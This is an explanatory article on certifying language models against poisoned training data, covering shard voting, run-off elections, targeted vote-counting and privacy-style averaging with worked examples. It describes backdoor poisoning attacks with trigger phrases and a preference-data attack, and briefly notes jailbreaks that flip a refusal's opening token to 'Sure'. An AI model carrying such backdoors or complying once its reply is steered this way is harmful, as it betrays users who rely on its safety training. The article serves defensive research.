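# Combining language models trained on separate data one token at a time, and what it guarantees against poisoned training data

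## Language models trained on separate parts of the data

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its training data is a very large collection of written examples, many of them from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore try to make the model misbehave by adding malicious examples to this data. One defence is to divide the training data into parts that share no examples, train a separate model on each part, and combine the models' predictions at every step of writing an answer. Each malicious example then affects only one model, which can make it possible to prove that a given number of malicious examples cannot change the answer.

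### How a language model produces text

Language models read and produce text in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) takes 50,000 as a typical vocabulary size. Given a prompt and any text that already follows it, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and "the" 0.03, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

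To generate text, a program picks one token from the model's distribution, either by taking the most likely token or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the context and runs the model again to get the distribution for the next token. Token i of the response to a prompt x comes from the distribution f(x, y<sub>&lt;i</sub>), where y<sub>&lt;i</sub> stands for all the response tokens chosen before it. The program stops at a length limit or when it picks a special token that marks the end.

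### Poisoning and the poisoning budget

Data poisoning means tampering with training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed roughly constant as the training set grew. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and planted documents that taught the model to answer a trigger with gibberish. At every size 250 documents were enough, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents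 were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A defender therefore does better to count poisoned examples than to use percentages. The poisoning budget, k, is the largest number of training examples that the defender assumes an attacker has added, removed or changed. Within that budget, the attacker may do anything, and may know the model's architecture, the training procedure and the rest of the data. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can cause a specified change in the output. It is stronger than a filter that catches the attacks it was tested on, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

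### Shards and votes

Most of the later work builds on Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) designed for classifiers. A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort pictures of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9.

Levine and Feizi first split the training data into non-overlapping parts, or shards. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, determines which shard each example goes into. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by the number of shards. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's position in a list, an attacker could insert one item at the top, shift every later item by one, and disturb all the shards at once.

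They then trained one model on each shard independently. They sorted each shard before training and fixed the random seed, so that the same shard always gives exactly the same model. Otherwise, a model's vote could change for reasons unrelated to an attack, and the proof would fail. Each model predicts a class for a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

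Adding or removing one example now changes one shard, and therefore one model and one vote. Rewriting an existing example can affect two shards, because the hash may send the new version to a different one. Levine and Feizi count a rewrite as a removal plus an insertion, which uses two units of the budget.

The proof makes no attempt to work out how much damage one bad example really does to a model. It grants the attacker full control over the vote of every shard that contains one. The best use of a captured shard is to take a vote away from the winner and hand it to the runner-up, which shrinks the vote margin, the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, by two. Write V₁ for the winner's votes and V₂ for the runner-up's. After k captures the count stands at V₁ − k against V₂ + k, and the winner is still strictly ahead if

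V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Suppose there are 20 shards, and the models cast 14 votes for class A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The margin is 10. A budget of k = 4 requires a margin of at least 9, so the defender can certify A against four poisoned examples. At worst, they switch four votes from A to B, making the count 10 to 8. A fifth switched vote would make it 9 to 9, and the outcome would depend on how the system breaks ties. (Levine and Feizi's exact formula accounts for tie-breaking and would certify k = 5 if A has a lower class number than B.) Other attacks are weaker, because switching C's two votes to B narrows the gap by only one vote each instead of two, and C itself starts 12 votes behind A.

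Even a unanimous vote of 20 to 0 satisfies the rule only up to k = 9. A defender who relied on the rule would need at least 501 models in complete agreement, each trained on roughly a five-hundredth of the data, to withstand the 250 planted documents used in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Models trained on small shards are weaker, and Levine and Feizi's results on two standard image collections give an idea of how much. The certified budget in the last column is the largest at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

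| Image collection | Shards | Accuracy of a single shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

Voting worked well on images of digits. With 1,200 shards, each model learned from about 50 images and got nearly a quarter of the test images wrong, yet the vote was right almost 96% of the time. It worked badly on photographs. Going from 50 shards to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certified budget, because models that weak seldom agree by a wide margin. With 1,000 shards, the vote was right on fewer than half of the images even without poisoning. More shards increase the most that a vote can certify, but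 how close it gets to that maximum depends on how much a model can learn from a small shard. Finite Aggregation, a later variant from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), gets somewhat larger certificates by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed pattern.

The rule is also very pessimistic about what a single document can do. An attacker with 250 documents and 20 shards can spread the documents out, which puts about 12 in each shard, or word them so that the hash sends them all to one shard, which captures one vote. Souly and colleagues got no backdoor from 100 documents, so 12 per shard might well achieve nothing. But this is a guess, because their experiments did not involve shard models and a different attack might need fewer documents. The certificate is useful because it does not depend on such guesses,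 but its certified budget may therefore be far below what a real attack would need.

### When the votes are already poisoned

The defender never sees clean data. Any poison is already in the shards when the models vote, so a margin of 10 may seem unreliable if the attacker controls some of the 14 votes for A.

Ghitu and Wicker stress that the guarantee does not require a clean training set. If an attacker made at most k changes to the clean dataset, then at most k changes would also restore it. A margin of 2k + 1 among the actual votes shows that every dataset within k changes of the actual one produces the same winner, and the clean dataset is one of those. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) likewise states its theorem as an equation between the predictions from two datasets, so it applies whichever of the two the defender holds. For example, suppose A has 14 votes and B has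 4, and four of A's votes came from poisoned shards. Undoing the attack could at most bring A down to 10 and raise B to 8, so A would still win.

The certificate therefore means that the output is what clean data would have given, provided that the attacker changed at most k examples. The vote count does not show how many examples the attacker changed, and if the number was 40, a certificate for k = 4 guarantees nothing. The certificate also does not guarantee that the output is correct, because models trained on clean data make mistakes, and a vote can certify a mistake as strongly as a correct answer.

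Backdoor triggers need no separate treatment, because an input that contains a trigger has its own votes and its own margin, like any other input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the protection to such inputs on the assumption that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. Language models trained on separate shards usually start as copies of one pretrained model, though, and voting among them does not remove any poisoning already in that model.

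### The same split in privacy research

Privacy researchers were splitting training data this way before Levine and Feizi did. They worry that a model trained on medical records may reveal something about one patient, which it cannot do if that patient's record was left out of its training data.

Their standard of protection is differential privacy. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one example and for any set S of possible outputs,

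Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148, which is a weak guarantee. The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise to an answer before releasing it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) worked out this technique for database queries in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

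Private voting by models trained on separate data goes back to Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, and credited earlier groups with versions of the underlying strategy. They trained "teacher" models on disjoint subsets of sensitive data and let them vote. Each training example can affect only one teacher, so it can change the vote counts of at most two classes, each by one. A plain vote can still leak private information, because a single teacher, and so perhaps a single patient's data, can decide the outcome when two classes are tied. PATE therefore adds noise to every count before picking the winner.

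Each announced winner weakens the privacy guarantee. With noise set so that one answer has an ε of 0.1, a general bound in the paper gives a total ε of about 5.8 after 100 answers and about 26 after 1,000. Papernot and colleagues limited this loss by having the teachers label a limited number of public examples and training a "student" model on the labels, so that users query only the student. A language model that took every token from a noisy vote would use 1,000 answers in a couple of pages.

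Privacy and protection against poisoning thus both require a training procedure that limits the influence of any one example, but the guarantees take different forms. Differential privacy allows each example to shift the probabilities slightly, whereas a voting certificate guarantees that the winner will not change if the poisoning stays within the budget, and guarantees nothing beyond it.

### What is different about text

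When predicting a single token, a language model is a classifier with 50,000 classes, so shard models can vote on the token and the margin rule can certify the winner, as with digit classification. Problems arise when the models go on to predict the token after it.

The margin rule compares votes on one fixed input. When shard models vote on the tenth token of a response, their input is the prompt plus the previous nine tokens. If an attacker changes the third token, the models vote on the tenth using an input for which the defender never counted votes, so the margin the defender found no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate this with a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulphate and heat the solution to 60 °C. Checking the margin on "2.3" is not enough to protect the quantity, because the number takes up several tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. An attacker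 who changed the opening "Add" to "Pipette" would change the input to every later vote in the sentence.

Voting on complete responses would avoid the dependence between steps, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup> possible responses of 100 tokens, or about 10<sup>470</sup>. Twenty shard models may agree on the substance of an answer but word it in twenty different ways, so that each response gets one vote and the margin is zero. Because there are so many possible responses, an attacker who can change the models' response may still be far from able to make them produce a particular harmful one. These two aims are nearly the same for a classifier with few classes, but here a defender has to decide which of them a certificate should rule out.

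## Voting on each token and certifying the winner

Ghitu and Wicker treat the two aims as separate properties. Take a prompt x, a system F<sub>D</sub> built from the dataset D, and the i-th token of its response. The token is stable for a budget k if the same training procedure would lead to the same token on every dataset within k changes of D. For validity, the defender names a harmful text t₁, t₂, … in advance, and its i-th token is ruled out for a budget k if no dataset within k changes makes the system produce it. Each property has a radius, the smallest number of changes that could break it:

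stability radius = min { r : some D′ within r changes of D has F<sub>D′</sub>(x)[i] ≠ F<sub>D</sub>(x)[i] }

validity radius = min { r : some D′ within r changes of D has F<sub>D′</sub>(x, t₁ … t<sub>i−1</sub>) = t<sub>i</sub> }

In the validity test, the models receive the prompt followed by the first i − 1 tokens of the harmful text, as if the attack had already succeeded up to that point.

Ghitu and Wicker think validity is often the more useful property for text. In their example, a safe cleaning tip begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water, while a dangerous one begins with "To" and recommends bleach and ammonia. Under stability, a change from "You" to "To" counts as a successful attack, even though many harmless tips begin with "To". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains many such near-equivalents, so a defender who insists on stability devotes most of the effort to differences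 that don't matter.

Validity requires someone to list the harmful texts, and ruling out "ammonia" after "mix bleach with" does not rule out a brand name for the same product. Stability needs no list, and it rules out every target except the token the system already produces. Stability is therefore the stronger property, but validity may still be certifiable when the votes are too close to certify stability.

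Both certificates start from hard votes, in which each shard model casts one vote for its most probable token, whatever that probability is. This discards information about the models' confidence, but it also limits a poisoned model's influence to one vote per token. A model that gives "ammonia" a probability of 0.9999 casts the same single vote as one that gives it 0.4 and every other token less. The defender can compute the certificate from the vote count while the system is writing. Ghitu and Wicker imagine an assistant at a financial firm that proposes a money transfer and marks each part of the instruction with the number of poisoned examples it withstands. An employee could then check the weakly certified details by hand.

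### How many votes a target needs

Ghitu and Wicker use Levine and Feizi's margin rule for stability. For validity, they introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which counts the votes an attacker would have to change to make a particular token win.

Suppose 20 shard models cast 12 votes for token A, 8 for token B and none for T, the harmful target. If poisoning two shards switches their models' votes from A to B, A and B tie at 10 votes each, and B wins if the system breaks ties in its favor. Otherwise, the attacker needs to switch a third shard's vote, which makes B win 11 to 9.

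Making T win takes many more changes. The attacker first moves four votes from A to T, leaving A and B with 8 each and T with 4, then keeps moving votes to T from whichever rival is ahead. After six changes, A and B have 7 each and T has 6. After seven, A and T have 7 each and B has 6, so T wins if ties go to T. After eight, T wins outright with 8 votes to 6 each for A and B.

No other order is faster. Every captured vote adds one to T's total regardless of which rival loses it, so the attacker's only choice is how to bring down the highest rival, and a vote taken from anyone but the current leader does not lower the highest count. If T starts with v<sub>T</sub> votes, x captured shards can lift it at least level with every rival when

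Σ<sub>c</sub> max(0, V<sub>c</sub> − v<sub>T</sub> − x) ≤ x,

where the sum runs over the rivals c and V<sub>c</sub> is the number of votes for c. The left side is the number of votes that the attacker must remove so that no rival ends above T. For 12, 8 and 0, it is 8 when x = 6, which is too many, and 6 when x = 7. The count is exact if one poisoned example really does capture a shard, and otherwise it is too low.

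The counting problem is older than language models, and researchers who study elections call it bribery. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* describes the same greedy method for ordinary plurality elections, in which someone bribes a supporter of a current winner to vote for their preferred candidate and repeats this until that candidate wins. It credits the result to Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra. Ghitu and Wicker add the use of this count as a certificate against poisoned training data.

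A target token with no votes can still be easy to elect when the other votes are spread out. Suppose twenty models split their votes evenly among ten harmless synonyms, and a harmful token T has none. Two captured shards are enough to tie T for the lead, and a third makes T the outright winner. A close race between two harmless tokens threatens validity much less than stability, but validity still requires the models to concentrate their votes.

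The length of the defender's list also matters, because the radius for ruling out several targets is the smallest of their individual radii. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) proves a relevant result for image classifiers. The smallest attack that makes a given class win can differ in size from the smallest that only lifts it past the current leader, as it does for T above, but the minimum over all classes is the same. This is because if lifting one class past the leader puts some other class on top, making that other class win takes no larger an attack. So when the harmful list contains every alternative, validity guarantees nothing beyond stability.

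Mohgaonkar and colleagues also drop the assumption that one poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote. For each model and each class, they calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to make the model vote for that class. They then find the fewest label changes that would change the winner. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* had studied the corresponding election problem, in which voters have different prices. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, this method certified ten shards against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the usual worst-case assumption did with 1,000 shards. This suggests that much of the apparent need for many shards comes from that assumption being too pessimistic. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers only changed labels, not new or rewritten examples. Fine-tuned language models are far from meeting either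 condition.

### A probable mistake in the formula

Ghitu and Wicker give their count as a closed formula, and it seems to be wrong whenever the target already has votes. Their algorithm keeps a running total, Φ, which the appendix describes as the target's cumulative vote count. It starts at v<sub>T</sub> and grows as the attacker moves votes over. The algorithm returns

r = Φ[s* − 1] + ⌊(V<sub>s*</sub> − Φ[s* − 1] + 1) · s* / (s* + 1)⌋,

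where s* is the number of leading tokens that the attacker has to cut down, V<sub>s*</sub> is the vote count of the lowest of them, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. This is the number of votes the target holds at the end of the attack. The number of captured shards is smaller by v<sub>T</sub>, and the formula never subtracts it.

The omission does no harm with 12, 8 and 0 votes, because v<sub>T</sub> is zero. The attacker has to take votes from two leaders, Φ[1] is 4, and the formula gives the correct answer, 4 + ⌊5 · 2/3⌋ = 7. Now suppose A has 12 votes, B has 5 and T has 3. The attacker only has to take votes from A, and the formula gives 3 + ⌊10 · 1/2⌋ = 8. But capturing five shards is enough to change the count to 7, 5 and 8, so T wins. According to Ghitu and Wicker's theorem, no budget below r can elect the target, so r = 8 would wrongly rule out this attack with five poisoned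 examples. Subtracting T's original 3 votes gives the correct answer of 5.

The idea behind the count is sound, and the mistake looks like a slip in writing it down. In their method for certifying several prompts together, Ghitu and Wicker use almost the same expression for the target's final vote level, and there they do subtract v<sub>T</sub>. There is also a smaller inconsistency about ties. The theorem covers budgets below r, but its restatement in the appendix includes r itself. With 12, 8 and 0 votes, a budget of 7 produces a tie that T might win.

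If the code behind the experiments follows the formula, the error could affect the validity results for both tool calls and first tokens. The error would be largest where the target is strongest. For example, when the target already leads by 14 votes to 6, the attacker doesn't need to change anything, but the formula returns at least 10. The stability results and the experiment with a real attack do not use this formula.

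### Run-off elections

A plain vote ignores every model whose favourite is neither the winner nor the runner-up. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) counts those models' preferences by adding a second round. Each model first votes for its favourite, then every model votes for whichever of the top two options it scores higher. Rezaei and colleagues designed this for image classifiers, but it suits language models well because a next-token distribution already ranks any two tokens.

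Suppose A has 8 of 20 votes, B has 6, and six other tokens have one each, with ties going to A. In a plain vote, an attacker who captures two shards can move two votes from A to B, and B wins 8 to 6, so A is safe against only one captured shard. Now suppose the six models that voted for other tokens all prefer A to B. A wins a run-off against B by 14 to 6, and an attacker needs five shards to make B win it.

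The attacker can also target the opening round, where A misses the run-off if two tokens overtake it. B is close behind, so the attacker can take four votes from A and give them all to C, one of the tokens with a single vote. The count is then 4 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, and A is out. The attacker could also replace A's opponent by moving three votes from B to C, which would send C into the run-off instead of B. This helps only if C would do better than B against A, and this example assumes it would do worse. The smallest successful attack then requires poisoning four shards, so A is safe against three poisoned shards, compared with one under the plain vote.

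The general certificate follows the same reasoning. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the cost of knocking the winner out of the opening round and another on the cost of beating it in the run-off, and take the smaller. The opening-round calculation is harder, because the attacker has to divide captured votes between two rivals. Define a gap as the winner's votes minus a rival's, plus one if the winner takes ties. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival closes that rival's gap by two and the other rival's gap by one. The cost for gaps g and h, as long as both are at least 2, is therefore

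cost(g, h) = 1 + min { cost(g − 1, h − 2), cost(g − 2, h − 1) }.

Once either gap is 1 or less, the minimum number of votes an attacker must change is half the larger gap, rounded up. In the example, the gaps are 3 for B and 8 for C, and the recursion gives 4.

Adding a run-off to Levine and Feizi's method raised the share of test images with certifiably correct predictions on three image collections. The largest gain on each collection was between 3 and 5 percentage points, and the gains came mainly at large poisoning budgets. Accuracy without poisoning fell slightly because the run-off also counts models that classify the particular image poorly.

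### Five hundred models choosing a tool

An AI agent is a language model that can operate other software, for example to search a database or send a message. It does this by writing a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format. Validity is well suited to tool calls because the alternatives form a finite list.

Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They tried adapting all 16 of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output, and adapting only the last three. An answer counted as accurate if the vote picked the right tool, and every other valid tool call counted as unsafe.

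| System | Accuracy | Median validity radius | Time per call on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| Vote of 500, all layers adapted | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| Vote of 500, last three layers adapted | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

A radius of 249 means that an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the training data, to cause one of the unsafe calls. This is nearly the largest radius possible with 500 shards. A radius this large also shows that models trained on only 100 examples each can agree almost unanimously, at least when they start from the same pretrained model and choose from a short list.

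The unsafe list contained every other valid call, so by Mohgaonkar and colleagues' argument, the result is close to a stability certificate. It shows that voting can scale to 500 language models, but it hardly tests the advantage of certifying validity over certifying stability.

If the reported radius is the smallest over all the unsafe calls, the suspected error would barely change the figure of 249. A tool with no votes can need 249 captured shards only if the leading tool has at least 497 votes. The runner-up then has at most three, so the correct radius is at least 247. The figure of 163 for the smaller adaptation is much less reliable. Suppose two tools had 244 votes each, with the other 12 votes scattered. The formula would give a smallest radius of 163, even though a single captured shard could decide which of the two leaders wins. The median case is probably nothing like this, but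 we can't rule it out from that figure alone.

The vote still chose the wrong tool in a third of the test cases. The comparison with the untuned model shows that the models learned something from 100 examples per shard. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so we can't tell how much sharding reduced accuracy.

The delay of 150 seconds comes from running 500 models one after another at 0.3 seconds each. Running them in parallel would reduce it to 0.3 seconds, but Ghitu and Wicker consider the hardware for 500 shards infeasible for real-time responses. Adapting only the last three layers made the system up to 5.9 times faster, presumably because all 500 models can share the calculations of the 13 unchanged layers. But it also reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points and the median radius by about a third.

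### The first token of a reply

The first token of a reply often determines whether a model refuses a harmful request. Some methods for bypassing safety training change an opening such as "Sorry" to "Sure", after which the model tends to comply. Ghitu and Wicker therefore measured how often they could certify this token.

They used preference data from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, in which each prompt has a pair of replies and a label for the better one. They divided the data into 20 shards and fine-tuned three language models on each, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For validity, the target was the first token of the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe reply. The table gives the share of test prompts certified at each poisoning budget.

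| Model | Guarantee for the first token | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability, plain vote | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| | Validity, plain vote | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability, plain vote | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
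| | Validity, plain vote | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability, plain vote | 91.8% | 79.7% | 67.4% | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| | Stability, run-off | 100% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 53.9% |
| | Validity, plain vote | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 38.6% |

Each stability certificate is a proof, but the percentages were measured on one set of prompts and could be lower on others. The models' votes were also slightly random, so the proof holds only if a model trained on a clean shard makes the same random choice whatever happens to the other shards, for instance by using a fixed seed.

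The run-off improved stability far more here than it did on images. For Gemma2-2B at k = 3, it raised the share of prompts certified as stable from 66.2% to 98.9%. A run-off certificate for three changes requires the winner to beat its opponent by at least 13 votes to 7, so the runner-up had little support on almost every prompt. The plain vote must often have been close because the remaining votes were scattered over several other tokens, and most of those models voted for the winner in a run-off. Such scattering is expected in text, where many tokens can begin a suitable reply.

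The run-off also weakens the argument for certifying validity separately, at least for the first token. At k = 7 and k = 9, its stability certificates covered more prompts than the validity certificates did for all three models. Proving that the token will not change also rules out the harmful target, unless the system was already producing it. The comparison is inexact because the validity tests used slightly less randomness. Ghitu and Wicker report no validity certificate for a run-off, which might cover more prompts than either.

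Validity appears to score higher at small budgets, but the suspected error puts those entries in doubt. A validity certificate is impossible when the target is the token the system already produces, so a true 100% at k = 1 would mean that none of the unsafe replies in the test began with the token the vote selected. That would be surprising, because replies to the same prompt often open with the same common words. When a reply does begin with the selected token, the formula without the subtraction would return a large radius. Recalculating from the stored votes would show whether this happened.

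Ghitu and Wicker also extend these certificates to several tokens, whole phrases and several prompts at once, using the same votes.

### An attack on the preference data

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the vote against a real attack, using a method from Fu and colleagues. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred replies mentioned a chosen subject (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla). The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the subject came up after the trigger than it did with a model trained on clean data.

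Voting made the attack less successful in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two levels of randomness. The table shows results for the subject on which the attack on the single model worked best, at the higher level of randomness.

| Model | Subject | Success against a single model | Success against the vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
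| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |

None of this follows from the certificates. A vote among 20 models can certify robustness to at most about nine poisoned examples. Altering a tenth of the data puts poison in practically every shard, so in the worst case the attacker controls all 20 votes.

The experiment also doesn't show why the attack failed. Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250, so that both systems used the same amount of computation. Each shard model therefore had a twentieth of the training and saw a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found, the shard models may have learned the backdoor badly. With less training, they may also have learned the intended behaviour less well. Testing one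 shard model on its own would help to separate the effect of voting from the effect of shorter training. The attack was also not designed to defeat a vote, so an attacker who knew about the shards might do better.

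## Averaging the models' predictions and limiting each part's influence

Voting uses only the most probable token from each model's next-token distribution. The alternative is to average the distributions and sample the next token from the average. Privacy researchers developed this approach because sampling can hide what any one shard contributed, and most systems already sample their tokens.

### Hiding one model in a random draw

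PATE adds noise to every vote count. This works for ten classes but badly for a whole vocabulary, because with so many counts the noise is likely to make some irrelevant token win. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this would happen when the right next token is certain. With the least noise they calculated would give adequate privacy, a wrong token would win about 15% of the time, and fewer than one in a hundred 30-token passages would have no wrong tokens.

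Drawing a word from the average of the models' predictions needs no added noise. Suppose 20 models predict the drug in a sentence about a patient. One has learned from a particular patient's file and gives "lithium" a probability of 0.5, while the other 19 give it 0.1. The average is 0.12, and without that model it would be 0.10, so someone who sees the word "lithium" learns very little about the file.

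Averaging alone is not enough. If only one model gives any probability to a patient's phone number, averaging makes the number less likely to leak, but if it does appear, it must have come from that model, however many others take part. The usual remedy is to mix in a public model, which has never seen the private data and gives every token at least a small probability.

### SubMix

SubMix, which Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) introduced in *SUBMIX*, decides at every token how much of the public model to mix in. It measures the difference between two distributions P and Q by their Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, this is

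D<sub>α</sub>(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ<sub>x</sub> Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))<sup>α</sup>,

where the sum runs over all tokens x. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows quickly when P favours tokens that Q considers unlikely. At order 2 it is simply the logarithm of Σ P(x)²/Q(x). Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratio between the two distributions, and in the limit only that ratio counts. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits exactly this ratio.

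Ginart and colleagues first divide the users whose texts make up the private data into k parts at random. They then split each part in half and fine-tune a copy of the public model on each half, which gives 2k models. Both halves are random samples of the same kind of text, so their models should make similar predictions unless one has memorised something.

For each part, SubMix mixes both models' predictions with the public model's and looks for the largest weight, λ<sub>i</sub>, at which the two mixtures stay within a set Rényi divergence of each other. If the two models agree, the weight can be 1. If one of them is about to reproduce a memorised phone number, it falls towards 0. SubMix averages these weights into a single λ* and averages all 2k models into one distribution h. The next token comes from

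λ* · h + (1 − λ*) · h<sub>public</sub>.

Each part also has a privacy budget. Before drawing a token, SubMix recalculates the mixture without each part in turn and deducts the divergence between the two versions from that part's budget. Once any part's budget runs out, SubMix issues a stop signal and takes that token and all later ones from the public model alone, so later answers reveal nothing more about the private data.

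However, the stopping point depends on the private data, so it can reveal a little about that data. Ginart and colleagues therefore prove a relaxed guarantee, which they call operational privacy, instead of standard differential privacy.

### PMixED and the pull towards a public model

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, obtained a standard privacy guarantee by fixing the limit for each token in advance. Their system, PMixED, has one fine-tuned model per shard. At each token, it selects each model independently with probability q. It moves each selected model's distribution towards the public model's, averages the results and draws one token. If no models are selected, it draws from the public model. The random selection strengthens the privacy guarantee because an observer cannot tell whether a given shard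 contributed to the answer.

PMixED pulls p toward the public distribution by taking a weighted mixture of the two, λ · p + (1 − λ) · p<sub>public</sub>. It uses the largest λ that keeps the Rényi divergence between the mixture and the public distribution within a bound in both directions. The table shows this calculation for a three-token vocabulary, using Rényi divergence of order 2.

| | Public model | Shard model | Mixture, λ = 1/2 | Mixture, λ = 1/4 |
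|---|---|---|---|---|
| "aspirin" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "ibuprofen" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "lithium" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Divergence from the public model | 0 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

For λ = 1/4, the sum is 0.5²/0.6 + 0.25²/0.3 + 0.25²/0.1 = 1.25, and its logarithm is about 0.223. (The divergence in the other direction is 0.113.) If the bound is 0.223, this shard model gets a quarter of the weight, and the probability of "lithium" rises from 0.10 to 0.25 instead of 0.70. If nine other models agree with the public one, the average for "lithium" is 0.115, compared with 0.10 without this shard.

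The bound comes from the total privacy budget. When all N models take part in every token, a total Rényi budget of ε spread over T tokens allows a divergence of

log(1 + N · (e<sup>(α−1)ε/T</sup> − 1)) / (4(α − 1)).

The allowed divergence grows with the number of models, because each has a smaller share of the average, and shrinks with the number of tokens. With 80 models, order 2 and a total budget of 2, the shard model in the example gets about 10% of the weight when the system must produce 1,000 tokens. It gets about 3% for 10,000 tokens and about 1% for 100,000, at which point the private data have almost no effect on the text.

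### Early results with GPT-2

Both groups tested their systems with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They mainly compared their systems with DP-SGD, which makes the training itself private by limiting each example's effect on the model and adding noise. A model trained this way can answer any number of queries without further loss of privacy. The table shows results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

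| | SubMix | PMixED |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens answered | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Reported privacy loss (ε) | 2 (Rényi, order 2) | 8 (with δ = 0.00001) |
| Perplexity of the public model | 37.5 | 38.63 |
| Perplexity of the system | 26.9 | 31.95 |
| Perplexity after DP-SGD | no better than the public model | about 33 |
| Perplexity after fine-tuning without protection | 20.0 | 25.11 |

SubMix thus achieved about 61% of the improvement that unprotected fine-tuning gave. The paper's introduction puts the figure at nearly 75%, without naming the dataset. SubMix's ε of 2 is on a different scale from PMixED's 8, so the lower number does not mean a stricter guarantee. The standard conversion for order 2 turns it into an ε of about 13.5 at the same δ, even before allowing for SubMix's relaxed definition. Most of the experiments used 8 parts, and Ginart and colleagues found that about 16 usually worked best.

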